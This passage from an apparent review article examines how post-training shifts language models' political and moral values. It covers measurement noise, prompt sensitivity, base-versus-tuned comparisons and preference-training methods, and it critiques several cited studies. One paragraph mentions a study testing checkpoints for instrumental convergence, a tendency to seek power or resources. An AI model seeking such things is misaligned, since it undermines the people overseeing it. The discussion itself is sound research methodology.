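Collecting more answers to the same questions has a limited effect on the interval. Part of the 0.35 standard deviation comes from randomness in the answers, and part comes from training affecting some questions more than others. If the second part alone has a standard deviation of 0.30, even an unlimited number of answers per question would only narrow the interval from ±0.10 to ±0.08. Asking 200 questions instead of 50, with the same number of answers to each, would narrow it to ±0.05. This assumes that the new questions are not close variants of the old ones, which would add little information.

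Some studies avoid random variation in answers by always taking the model's most probable next token. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) does this for 16 checkpoints of one Olmo 3 model. It tests for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like power or resources because they are useful for almost any goal. Every checkpoint gets the same 76 tasks, system prompt and judge, so the comparison between checkpoints on those tasks is clean. A second judge model scores all the answers again as a check. But when two options are nearly tied, a small change in their probabilities can change the answer completely, and results from one system prompt don't show whether another would give the same pattern.

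An interval covers only the sources of noise that the researchers varied. A value shift has at least five: the random sampling of answers, the wording of the questions, the selection of questions, the surrounding context, and the random seed of the training run. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) is unusually explicit about this limit. The researchers refitted their analysis model from 30 random starting points, which addresses only one source of noise, and they note that the resulting spread leaves out uncertainty from the language models' answers, the human participants and the choice of policy proposals.

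Whether a shift is distinguishable from noise is a separate question from whether it is large enough to matter. To judge size, Zhang and colleagues count an intervention as effective only if it moves a value by an amount comparable to the typical difference between national populations. A shift could pass this threshold and still be noise if the measurement were poor enough.

### Wording and context

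Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how much a trivial change of wording can move a model's score on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and places respondents on an economic and a social axis. They wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on", and kept everything else the same, with no randomness in the answers. Between the two most distant versions, Mistral 7B moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) and GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both shifts exceed the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23.

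These are the extremes of ten wordings, so two wordings picked at random would usually differ less. Both models stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the chart throughout. Röttger and colleagues also express the moves as percentages, with GPT-3.5 becoming 117.1% more left-leaning, but these percentages depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point, and the same move starting from −0.1 would have been about 1,700%.

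Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a personality test with 60 questions for each of five traits, using the prompt from each of three earlier studies in turn. The prompts presented the rating scale differently, and the scores differed significantly for all traits in most of the comparisons. Each earlier group had considered its own prompt a reasonable way to give such a test, so the differences are hard to blame on a badly chosen prompt.

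In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues had 21 models hold a short conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, and then answer Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. None of these topics should affect anyone's values. For each model, they correlated the order of the ten values after one topic with the order after another. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable, with a correlation of 0.84, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 had a correlation of 0.48. For comparison, the paper cites correlations of 0.59 for people followed from age 20 to 28 and 0.66 for children followed from 10 to 12. The order of values therefore changed more between conversation topics in some models than it did over eight years in the young adults.

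Sensitivity to wording or context can undermine a before-and-after comparison when the two checkpoints react differently. If a new wording raises both scores by the same amount, the difference between them is unaffected. Kovač and colleagues found that the checkpoints do react differently. Every tuned model they tested was more stable than its base version, with Llama-2-70B's stability score rising from 0.17 before tuning to 0.47 after.

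Such low stability limits what a rank correlation between the two versions can show. A standard formula from psychometrics estimates the correlation that researchers will observe between two unreliable profiles:

$$r_{observed} \approx r_{true} \times \sqrt{r_{base} \times r_{tuned}}$$

The stability figures are 0.17 and 0.47, and the square root of their product is about 0.28. That is the correlation we would expect from comparing one conversation topic for each version, even if tuning had left the underlying order of Llama-2-70B's values intact. Someone who did not know the stability figures would probably conclude that training had rearranged the model's values.

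All of these models are old, and newer ones handle instructions far better, but they are still sensitive to how the prompt is written. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the prompt of the Political Compass Test for Gemma and Qwen models. In all seven models with more than a billion parameters, each of five factors had a significant effect on both axes: the language, the phrasing of the instructions, the order of the options, the wording of the persona and the presence of a disclaimer. The weakest combined result had a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. That rules out chance but is little guide to the size of the effect, since even a small effect becomes significant with enough queries. The p-values also combine tests for six ideological personas by Fisher's method, which can give a tiny p-value when only one of the six shows a strong effect.

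According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), Rupprecht and colleagues also found that larger models were generally more robust on questions from the World Values Survey, but that all models remained sensitive to paraphrasing.

Zhang and colleagues placed each of 242 survey items in 625 contexts, which combined four factors (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most easily, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. A shift of a given size is therefore more convincing for benevolence than for power, unless the researchers have averaged over many contexts.

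Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested the most recent models in this research, ten in all, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They compared each model's profile on Schwartz's questionnaire with its profile on 1,440 questions about concrete conflicts, such as a government plan for mass surveillance, which sets security against self-direction. Relative to the other values, tradition rose by an average of 0.78 points on a six-point scale and benevolence by 0.64, both in all ten models. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99, in nine of the ten. The models had no training between the two tests. An earlier comparison found a rise of 0.88 points between base and tuned models, also on a six-point scale but not measured relative to the other values. Changing the test can therefore move a profile about as much as post-training appears to.

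Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also told the models to argue for one side or the other. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model scored highest on the value when it argued for it, lowest when it argued against it, and in between with no instruction. This large effect of context is not noise, because a model that argues the assigned side is doing what the user asked.

A good before-and-after study would calculate the shift separately for each of several wordings and contexts, and treat the spread of those shifts as part of the error. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a statistical test along these lines for simulated surveys, in which language models play the respondents. The test is meant to give conclusions about the difference between two groups that stay stable across equivalent prompts.

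### Would retraining give the same shift?

Researchers can measure a checkpoint's score very precisely by asking it the same questions thousands of times, but all the answers come from the same weights. Training the model again on the same data with a different random seed would change the order of the examples and other random choices, and so produce different weights. Researchers can't tell from repeated sampling of one checkpoint how much the models from different runs would vary.

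A shift can be measured precisely in one model while the training method's average effect remains uncertain. In a hypothetical case, one run of preference training shifts support for immigration by 0.20, with an interval of ±0.02 based on many thousands of answers. The researchers then retrain twice with new seeds and get shifts of 0.05 and 0.31. The average of the three runs is 0.19, but with only three runs the 95% interval extends from about −0.14 to 0.51. The first model's shift is still real and matters to anyone who uses that model, but there is almost no evidence that the training method itself increases support for immigration.

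*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* repeated all five of its training sequences with two additional seeds, and the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data each time. The result also held with other prompt templates. Three runs are enough to show that a large effect with a consistent sign is not a fluke of one seed, but they give only a rough estimate of how much its size varies. Outsiders can't repeat the training of commercial models and most open ones. Results from several model families are a partial substitute, but the families differ in more than the seed, so the seed's effect can't be separated from the other differences.

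### Testing many values at once

When there is no real change, a 95% interval still excludes zero one time in twenty. With ten values and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Testing each of the 265 values in *Where Do LLM Values Come From* separately would produce about 13 false alarms on average if training had no effect. A study of 11 topics with three stances each has 33 changes to test per training run, and adding models, datasets or training methods multiplies that number.

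The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten values, each test has to meet a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, and the interval in the earlier example widens from ±0.10 to ±0.14. A shift of 0.12, which would be significant if it were the only one tested, no longer is. For hundreds of values this becomes very strict, and researchers often prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported shifts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is 0.05 times its position in the list divided by the number of tests. With ten tests, the smallest p-value is compared with 0.005, the second with 0.010, and so on. The last p-value that is no greater than its threshold counts as significant, as do all those before it.

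Values also tend to move together. If training makes a model refuse more often, dozens of safety-related values may rise at once, and forty significant results could reflect a single change in behaviour. Bonferroni still limits false alarms then, but neither procedure shows how many separate changes took place.

Selecting results after seeing them causes a similar error. The largest of 265 measured shifts is probably large partly because noise added to the real change, so a second measurement would tend to be smaller. Researchers can avoid this by choosing which values to study in advance, or by using half of the questions to find the largest shifts and the other half to measure them.

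## Shifts reported between released base and tuned models

The easiest way to measure a value shift is to ask the same questions of a base model and a tuned model that have already been released. Researchers don't have to train anything, so one study can cover dozens of pairs. The best-known early comparisons of this kind were about American politics.

### Early results on politics and national opinion

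Santurkar and colleagues gave their OpinionQA test to nine base and tuned models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and scored how closely each model's answers matched those of different groups of Americans. The contrast between base and tuned models is clearest in OpenAI's davinci (base) and text-davinci-003 (tuned).

| Model | Match with very conservative Americans | Match with very liberal Americans |
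|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.711 |
| Difference | −0.111 | −0.057 |

The tuned model matched both very liberal and very conservative Americans less well than the base model did. The evidence for a leftward move is that the match with very conservative Americans fell further. The base model was 0.004 closer to very conservative Americans, while the tuned model was 0.050 closer to very liberal ones. On a question with four options, 0.050 is about 0.15 of the step from one option to the next, so the tilt is modest.

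The scores in both columns probably fell because the answers had become more definite, and the alignment score, as shown earlier, can favour answers spread evenly over the options. For example, Santurkar and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99% when the public was divided.

These two models also differ in their base training. OpenAI released davinci in 2020, but built text-davinci-003 on a later base model, code-davinci-002, which was trained on text and a large amount of program code. The table therefore combines the effects of tuning and different base training, which can't be separated using the four scores.

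In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's own models, with up to 52 billion parameters, at several points in preference training. They used a language model to write large sets of statements that a person with a given view would or would not make, then asked each checkpoint whether it would say them. More preference training led the models to express stronger political views on gun rights and immigration, generally in a liberal direction. Because the checkpoints shared a starting point, different base training can't explain the result. But the result comes from a single developer's training recipe and from statements whose political content is obvious.

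In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared base and tuned versions of open models with survey answers from many countries. They found that tuning increased agreement with American respondents relative to respondents in countries such as China, Jordan and Nigeria. They also found that when a prompt asked where the speaker came from, a reward model gave higher scores to answers naming English-speaking Western countries than to answers naming countries in the Middle East or Africa. This doesn't prove that reward models caused the shift in opinions, but it shows that the training signal can favor some countries over others without anyone having asked for it.

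In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five base models scored near the centre. Rozado treats the base results as inconclusive because those models often failed to answer coherently, and a model that answers at random also scores near the centre. The study is good evidence of where tuned models of that period stood on such tests, but much weaker evidence of how far tuning had moved them.

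### Ten values and 106 models

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a far larger comparison, based on the Schwartz values instead of politics. To score their 106 models and the human survey respondents on the same ten values, they had five language models vote on which values each survey item expresses. All five assigned the question of how important friends are in one's life to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence seems the obvious choice by Schwartz's definitions.

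Assignments like this one affect how far we can trust the profiles. Nine of the 12 closed models that Zhang and colleagues list individually, including GPT-5, had stimulation as their top value, ahead of benevolence and universalism. That would be a strange priority for an assistant and may partly mean that the models rate friendship highly. The later GPT-5.2 ranked stimulation eighth out of ten values on the conflict questions that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used.

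Zhang and colleagues mapped the profiles in two dimensions, and the narrow cluster of advanced models lies at the edge of the human population. The same nine closed models were closest to the rarest of five human types in the survey data, a type that accounts for 10.5% of respondents and combines high stimulation, power and self-direction.

The cluster looks less narrow in the distances that the paper lists alongside the map. Doubao 1.5 was 0.536 from the average human profile and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from it, so the two models must be at least 0.97 apart. If these distances refer to the ten original values, as their size suggests, the models are at least twice as far apart as the two most different countries, which are 0.484 apart. Six of the 12 closed models come from OpenAI, and that shared origin would produce some clustering whatever the general effect of tuning.

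The paper's evidence that answers change between repeated queries comes from the emoji task described earlier, so we can't use it to estimate a margin of error for the value profiles.

### What the reported distances measure

Zhang and colleagues report the shift in values between base and tuned models for 24 pairs from the Llama and Qwen families. The shift is 0.162 for Llama 2 13B, 0.180 for Llama 2 7B and 6.032 for Llama 3.1 8B. They interpret the increase as a sign that later tuning procedures constrain a model's values more strongly.

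The researchers measured how far the base model and the tuned model each were from the centre of the human population, and reported the difference between the two distances. This difference doesn't measure how far the model moved, because a model that moved halfway round a circle around that centre would score zero.

Qwen2.5 7B comes close to this case. Its distance from the human centre went from 4.07 to 4.45, so the reported change is only 0.375. But the direction from the model to the human centre turned by 55.5°. If both angles start from the same reference line, the law of cosines gives the smallest distance that the model can have moved:

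$$\sqrt{4.07^2 + 4.45^2 - 2 \times 4.07 \times 4.45 \times \cos 55.5^\circ} \approx 4.0$$

The actual movement was therefore at least ten times the reported change.

All these distances also come from the two-dimensional UMAP map, as the paper's methods section confirms, so they share its distortions. Distances between groups that are far apart are especially unreliable and can change with the map's settings. The distance for Llama 3.1 8B is 37 times that for Llama 2 13B, but this doesn't show that Llama 3.1 8B's values changed 37 times as much, or even that they changed more.

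Zhang and colleagues also tested each model with the instruction "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt. In 11 of the 24 pairs, this changed the base model's distance from the human centre of the same map more than tuning did. For the base version of Llama 2 13B, the instruction changed the distance by 2.246, almost 14 times the change from tuning.

The direction of the changes is easier to interpret than their size, and it is inconsistent. Tuning moved 13 of the 24 models further from the human centre and 11 closer to it, which is about what chance would produce. Nine of the 18 Qwen pairs moved further away and nine moved closer, although the paper's main text describes Qwen's tuning as moving values almost directly towards the human reference. Llama 3.1 8B's distance from the human centre rose from 1.704 to 7.736. The size of the change appears to grow from one Llama generation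 to the next up to Llama 3.1, but the two Llama 3.2 models changed by only 1.483 and 1.288.

The tuned model's answers consistently covered a smaller area of the map than the base model's in Bloom 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. UMAP can distort density as well as distance, so the amount of shrinkage means little, but the finding fits the very definite answers of text-davinci-003. The shrinkage may partly reflect a gain in competence, because a base model that fails to follow some questions will give scattered scores even if it has no wider range of values to express.

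### Personal preference against local custom

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) compared base and tuned models on choices with no obviously approved answer. They built 318,720 test items from two collections of cultural knowledge. Each item describes a social situation in a named country, a local custom, and a personal preference that conflicts with the custom. At a dinner in India, for example, guests should wait for the host, but one guest would like to start while the food is hot. The model chooses between following the custom and allowing the preference, with the two options presented in random order.

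Tuning moved the models in different directions. Llama 3.1 8B shifted furthest towards allowing the preference, and Qwen3 4B shifted slightly the same way. DeepSeek 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Mistral 7B shifted towards following the custom, with Mistral 7B shifting the most of the three.

When Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in five countries what they would do in such situations, the share of answers that put the preference first ranged from 23% in the United States to 42% in Brazil. A shift towards preference could bring a model closer to people's answers or take it further away, depending on where the model started and which people it is compared with, so neither direction counts as an improvement.

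The tuned Mistral model was an extreme case, allowing the preference in fewer than 1% of the items from either collection. A habit of picking the same letter can't explain this, because the options were randomised and the figure would have been near 50%. Borah and colleagues also gave the models 63 of the scenarios as a survey. The same Mistral model allowed the preference in 8.5% of cases when asked what was socially appropriate, and in 42.6% when asked what it would personally do. Much of its apparent strictness about custom therefore depends on the question, and anyone who compared the model before and after tuning using only the original question would attribute that strictness to the model.

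The results also depend on the source of the scenarios. The tuned DeepSeek model allowed the preference in 23.8% of the items from one collection and 2.1% of those from the other. For OLMo the figures were 3.2% and 20.7%, so the ranking of the two models reverses. The large shifts in Llama and Mistral deserve more weight than a small one like Qwen's, which could depend on the mix of scenarios.

### One pair under pressure

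Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after instruction tuning, using the conflict questions they had developed for newer models. They call the comparison exploratory because it covers only one pair of models.

The base model could already argue an assigned side before tuning. When the prompt assigned it a character who favours one side of a conflict, such as a strategist intent on state power, its answer expressed that side's value more strongly, and it expressed that value less when the prompt assigned the opposing character. This held for all ten values in both the base and tuned versions.

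The two versions differed more when the prompt invited criticism of a value. The researchers told the model that, according to some critics, prioritising the value could cause harm, and asked it to analyse the criticism. A judge model then rated the attitude of the answer from −2, a rejection of the value, to +2, a strong defence of it. The tuned model's answers were rated as more critical of power (−1.35, against −0.67 for the base model) and more supportive of universalism (+0.58, against +0.15). Clearer writing could produce the same shifts, however. If the base model's essays wander, a judge will tend to rate them closer to zero than better-organised essays with the same leaning.

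In the third test, models received an urgent message that required an immediate choice between two values, labelled Option A and Option B, with no compromise allowed. The table shows how much each value's relative priority changed compared with the same conflicts without the pressure.

| Value | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
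| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

The most striking apparent difference in the comparison is that the base model favours power at the expense of universalism under pressure, and tuning removes most of the effect. But the scenario list always puts power, stimulation and hedonism first in their conflicts, and conformity and universalism second, and the prompt template makes the first value Option A. A base model that always chose Option A would produce the same pattern of pluses and minuses. Until someone repeats the test with the options swapped, the base column is weak evidence about values, and so is the difference between the columns.

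### Changes inside the models

A base model and its tuned version differ in their internal activity as well as their answers. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined this activity in seven such pairs while the models processed text about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity in moral foundations theory). For each concern, they used short moral scenarios to find a corresponding direction in each model's activity. Then they checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern lay further along the direction than other posts.

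All five concerns were separable in this way in all seven base models, so models learn the distinctions before any tuning. The effect of post-training on this separation varied by model. Measured in standard deviations of the scores, separation rose by 0.35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B it fell for all five concerns, by 0.09 to 0.34.

The falls may be somewhat exaggerated, because Yu and colleagues measured each pair at the layer where the base model had shown its best separation. Any luck in that choice favours the base model, so a tuned model would tend to look slightly worse even if nothing had changed. The rises are more convincing because they occurred despite this bias.

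The researchers also shifted the models' internal activity along each direction and recorded how their answers to a moral questionnaire changed. Tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B responded more strongly than their base versions, while all four tuned Qwen models responded less strongly than theirs. Neither result means that a model became more or less moral, because a model can distinguish care from loyalty clearly and still recommend neither. The study adds evidence that tuning affects model families differently, even in measurements that don't rely on the models' ordinary answers.

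### Which directions recur

| Change from base to tuned model | Models compared | Same direction across families? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers become more concentrated | OpenAI, Bloom, Llama | Yes, so far |
| Political answers tilt towards liberal views | OpenAI (not a matched pair), Anthropic | Yes, but only two developers |
| Opinions move closer to American ones, relative to some other countries | Several open models | Mostly |
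| Values move closer to the human average | 24 Llama and Qwen pairs | No: 11 closer, 13 further away |
| Personal preference gains over custom | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, OLMo, Mistral | No: gains in the first two, losses in the other three |
| Criticism of power and defence of universalism both become stronger | Qwen2.5-32B | Unknown: one pair |
| Moral concerns become more distinct internally | Llama, Mistral, Qwen | No: mixed, with falls for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B |

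Questionnaire scores for benevolence and universalism also rise after tuning in most of the model pairs researchers have tested, though the items make it fairly obvious which answer is kind.

The best-supported pattern is that tuned models give more concentrated answers, which is a change in the form of the answers more than their content. Among the changes in content, the political tilt has the most support, but much of that evidence comes from models that are now several years old. Sorting the model families into two types doesn't explain the rows that disagree, because Llama matches Qwen and differs from Mistral on custom and preference, but matches Mistral and differs from Qwen in the internal measurements.

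Tuning can shift two models in opposite directions and still leave them with the same score. Suppose that two tuned models both allow the personal preference in 30% of cases. If one base model started at 20% and the other at 40%, the first shifted towards preference and the second towards custom. The direction of a shift depends on the starting point as much as on the tuning, which is a good reason to report the base and tuned scores as well as the difference between them.

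### A whole recipe, not a single cause

A released base model and its tuned version differ by everything the developer did after base training. For Olmo 3, that means three stages of training, each with its own data. The tuned model is also usually prompted in a chat format that the base model doesn't require. If the two models answer questions about immigration differently, the cause could be any one of these changes or a combination that has an effect only when all its parts are present, so the comparison links the shift only to the changes as a whole.

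Comparing several model families might help identify the cause of a shift, because one can look for what families with the same shift have in common. Borah and colleagues try this using the developers' published model descriptions. Meta describes Llama 3.1 as tuned with human feedback for helpfulness and safety, which might teach a model to treat a stated preference as a legitimate goal. Mistral describes its model mainly as a demonstration of fine-tuning. This difference could plausibly explain why the two models shifted in opposite directions, but Borah and colleagues call their analysis correlational. OLMo 2 also does not fit the explanation well, since it went through preference training too but shifted towards custom.

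Five families are too few for this kind of reasoning. If each family has a one-half chance of having a given recipe feature, the chance that Llama and Qwen both have it and the other three lack it, or the reverse, is 2 in 32, or about 6%. Someone who checked 20 unrelated features would expect to find at least one perfect match by chance. Real recipes differ in far more than 20 ways, and the base models differ too.

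Agreement between model families is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their training recipes are not independent. Developers reuse public collections of instructions and preferences, many of which contain answers or judgements from the same few commercial models. For example, OLMo 2's preference training used data in the style of UltraFeedback, a collection in which GPT-4 rated the answers. If several families lean the same way politically, the cause could be something about tuning in general or one influential dataset that they all learned from.

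Someone who only has to choose between the two released models can mostly ignore this, because they will get the overall difference whatever caused it. To find the cause, researchers would instead have to train the same base model several times, changing one part of the training at a time.

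## What training data, training method and starting model each contribute

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, and trained copies of them on two instruction datasets. They then applied preference training, using PPO, DPO or SimPO on several sets of preference data. When two runs differ in only one of these choices, that choice explains any difference in the answers beyond noise.

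They measured the checkpoints with the 550 questions and GPT-4o labels described earlier. In addition to checking labels by hand, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 answers, and it chose the same stance as GPT-4o for 93% of them. The labels therefore don't depend much on which of the two models assigns them, though both could make the same mistakes.

### Two instruction datasets, two directions

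WildChat contains real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both runs used the same base model, test questions and scorer, so the datasets must account for most of the difference.

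To find out whether the datasets leaned this way, the researchers searched each one for examples similar in meaning to the test questions and had GPT-4o label their stances. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, and in Alpaca 67% were supportive, so each model had moved towards the most common stance in its training data. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the WildChat-trained model's apparent neutrality on immigration may therefore be a tendency to decline to answer, learned from the chatbot's replies in the data.

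The shift came within about the first 9% of training, but that can still be a lot of training. WildChat has 255,751 training examples, and the first checkpoint was saved after 64,000 of them, more than the 46,801 in all of Alpaca.

WildChat and Alpaca also differ in size, in the kind of request and in the model that wrote the answers, so comparing them can't show that the share of each stance is what matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* isolates the share by using survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. The researchers wrote 25 paraphrases of each question and varied the share of answers that came from one group from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The models' answers followed this share and exaggerated it. Their answers to questions that the training had not covered moved in the same direction, but less.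 When the models reasoned before answering, the exaggeration mostly disappeared, but their answers still followed the share.

So the mix of opinions in the data can shift a model by itself, but counting those opinions won't necessarily predict the shift. In another part of the same study, small models trained only on a larger model's answers to ordinary tasks, including school mathematics, still moved towards the larger model's political and religious leanings. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the instruction data often works surprisingly poorly. Deleting WildChat's refusals might therefore leave some of the model's neutrality in place.

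### What PPO, DPO and SimPO optimise

All three preference methods train on prompts x, each paired with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. In the formulas below, π_θ(y|x) is the model's probability of producing answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is that probability before preference training.

In PPO, the model writes its own answers and a reward model r scores them. Training maximises

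$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{KL}\left( \pi_\theta(y|x) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(y|x) \right)$$

The second term penalizes movement away from the starting model. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty per unit of movement.

DPO, which needs no reward model, minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma(\beta \Delta) \right], \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}$$

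where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Δ measures how much training has widened the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. It starts at 0, and the loss falls as it grows. Only the gap counts, so the chosen answer doesn't have to become more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows a small model in which both answers became less likely while the gap between them widened, with the lost probability going to other answers. Nothing in the formula controls which stance those other answers take.

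SimPO doesn't compare the model with its earlier self. It gives each answer the score

$$s(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Training then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\big( \beta \, ( s(y_w) - s(y_l) ) - \gamma \big) \right]$$

Here γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should win.

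All three methods reinforce whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Suppose both answers to the immigration question argue for keeping the border open, but the chosen one is better organised. Training on this pair teaches the model to organise its answers. Because both answers support immigration, it should do little to increase or reduce the model's support for immigration.

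### Why ordinary preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues compared the stance probabilities of the two answers in each pair from two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, while people judged those in HH-RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both datasets, most of the differences in stance were very small, and the answers differed more in length, tone and style. After training on either dataset, the models largely kept the stances they had learned in instruction tuning.

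"Largely" allows for some variation, though. The paper lists UltraFeedback results for three methods on three topics (abortion, immigration and action on climate change), and in all nine cases support rose and neutral answers became less common. With SimPO, support for action on climate change rose by 0.27. The two answers in most pairs may take the same stance, but the dataset has 60,908 pairs, so even a small percentage with a consistent difference would amount to thousands of examples. If the rejected answer in those pairs was often a refusal or an evasion, training would produce this shift from neutrality to support.

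### Pairs with opposite stances

To test whether the data or the methods caused the small shifts, the researchers built preference data with a large difference in stance. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. The researchers always marked the supporting answer as preferred in one condition and the opposing answer in the other.

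The appendix lists the change for each topic. The table shows the average over all 11 topics, counting only the stance that training rewarded.

| Model and instruction data | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
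| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

Preference training can change a model's stances a lot when the two responses in each pair disagree. DPO produced far larger shifts in the first four rows than on any of the three topics with UltraFeedback. This supports the explanation that ordinary preference data changes stances little because the responses in each pair agree.

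The table supports the paper's conclusions about the individual methods less well. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already favours and only partly shifts it towards one it doesn't. That fits Qwen, which moved about half as far towards opposition as towards support. But Llama, after the same instruction data, moved slightly further towards opposition. (Support may have started higher and had less room to rise.)

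Their main example of a partial shift also contains an error. According to the main text, support for immigration changed by 0.46 when DPO rewarded opposition, and opposition did not become the model's dominant stance. In the appendix, however, it is opposition that rose by 0.46, while support fell by 0.06 and neutral answers fell by 0.40. Support rose by 0.53 from the same starting point in the other condition, so here it must have started at 0.47 at most and fallen to 0.41 at most. Opposition ended at 0.46 or more, so it had overtaken support.

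PPO barely changed the two models trained on WildChat, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But the same penalty applied to the Llama model trained on Alpaca, and PPO shifted it by 0.36 towards opposition, further than DPO did. A possible reason for the difference is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself. If most of those answers take no side, the reward model has few stances to reward or punish.

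This last result needs confirmation, because the appendix contains a second error. All 198 changes it lists for Qwen 3 4B after Alpaca match those for Llama 3 3B after Alpaca to two decimal places, although the drift times differ. One set of figures must be a copy of the other, and it isn't clear which model they belong to.

Comparing the columns of the table is also risky because the methods used different learning rates. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, and DPO's was 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's. Each setting followed published recommendations, so the table is a reasonable comparison of three common recipes, but it can't show how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its formula and how much from its larger steps. The researchers attribute SimPO's small shifts to its margin, γ, saying that the pressure to change fades once the chosen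 answer wins by enough. But according to the appendix, SimPO's shift towards supporting immigration peaked only at the end of the run (a drift time of 1.00, where the main text has 0.34), so the model may simply have been changing slowly.

The results for one topic, racism, suggest a problem with the scorer. When DPO rewarded answers opposing racism, Llama's measured opposition to racism rose by 0.15, but its measured support for racism rose by 0.18. Such training is unlikely to have made the model racist. GPT-4o, which classified whether each answer "supports the given topic", may have counted agreement with an anti-racist proposal as support for racism.

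### The direction of β

In DPO, a larger β is usually understood to keep the trained model closer to the starting model, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes it this way. DPO's formula comes from the same objective as PPO's, in which β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Bhatia and colleagues describe β in the usual way for PPO, but for DPO they write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to its starting point and a larger β permits bigger changes.

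In DPO, a small β makes the model move much further before the loss levels off. The loss is nearly flat once σ(βΔ) is close to 1, and σ(βΔ) reaches 0.95 when βΔ is about 2.9. The gap Δ therefore has to grow to about 29 with β = 0.1, but only to about 3.3 with β = 0.9.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used DPO to train eight open models to express particular values, with four settings of β. The models trained for fairness expressed it in 82% of their answers at β = 0.01, 47% at β = 0.1 and 39% at β = 0.9. Most other values followed the same pattern, but deception and violence, which the models rarely expressed at all, did not.

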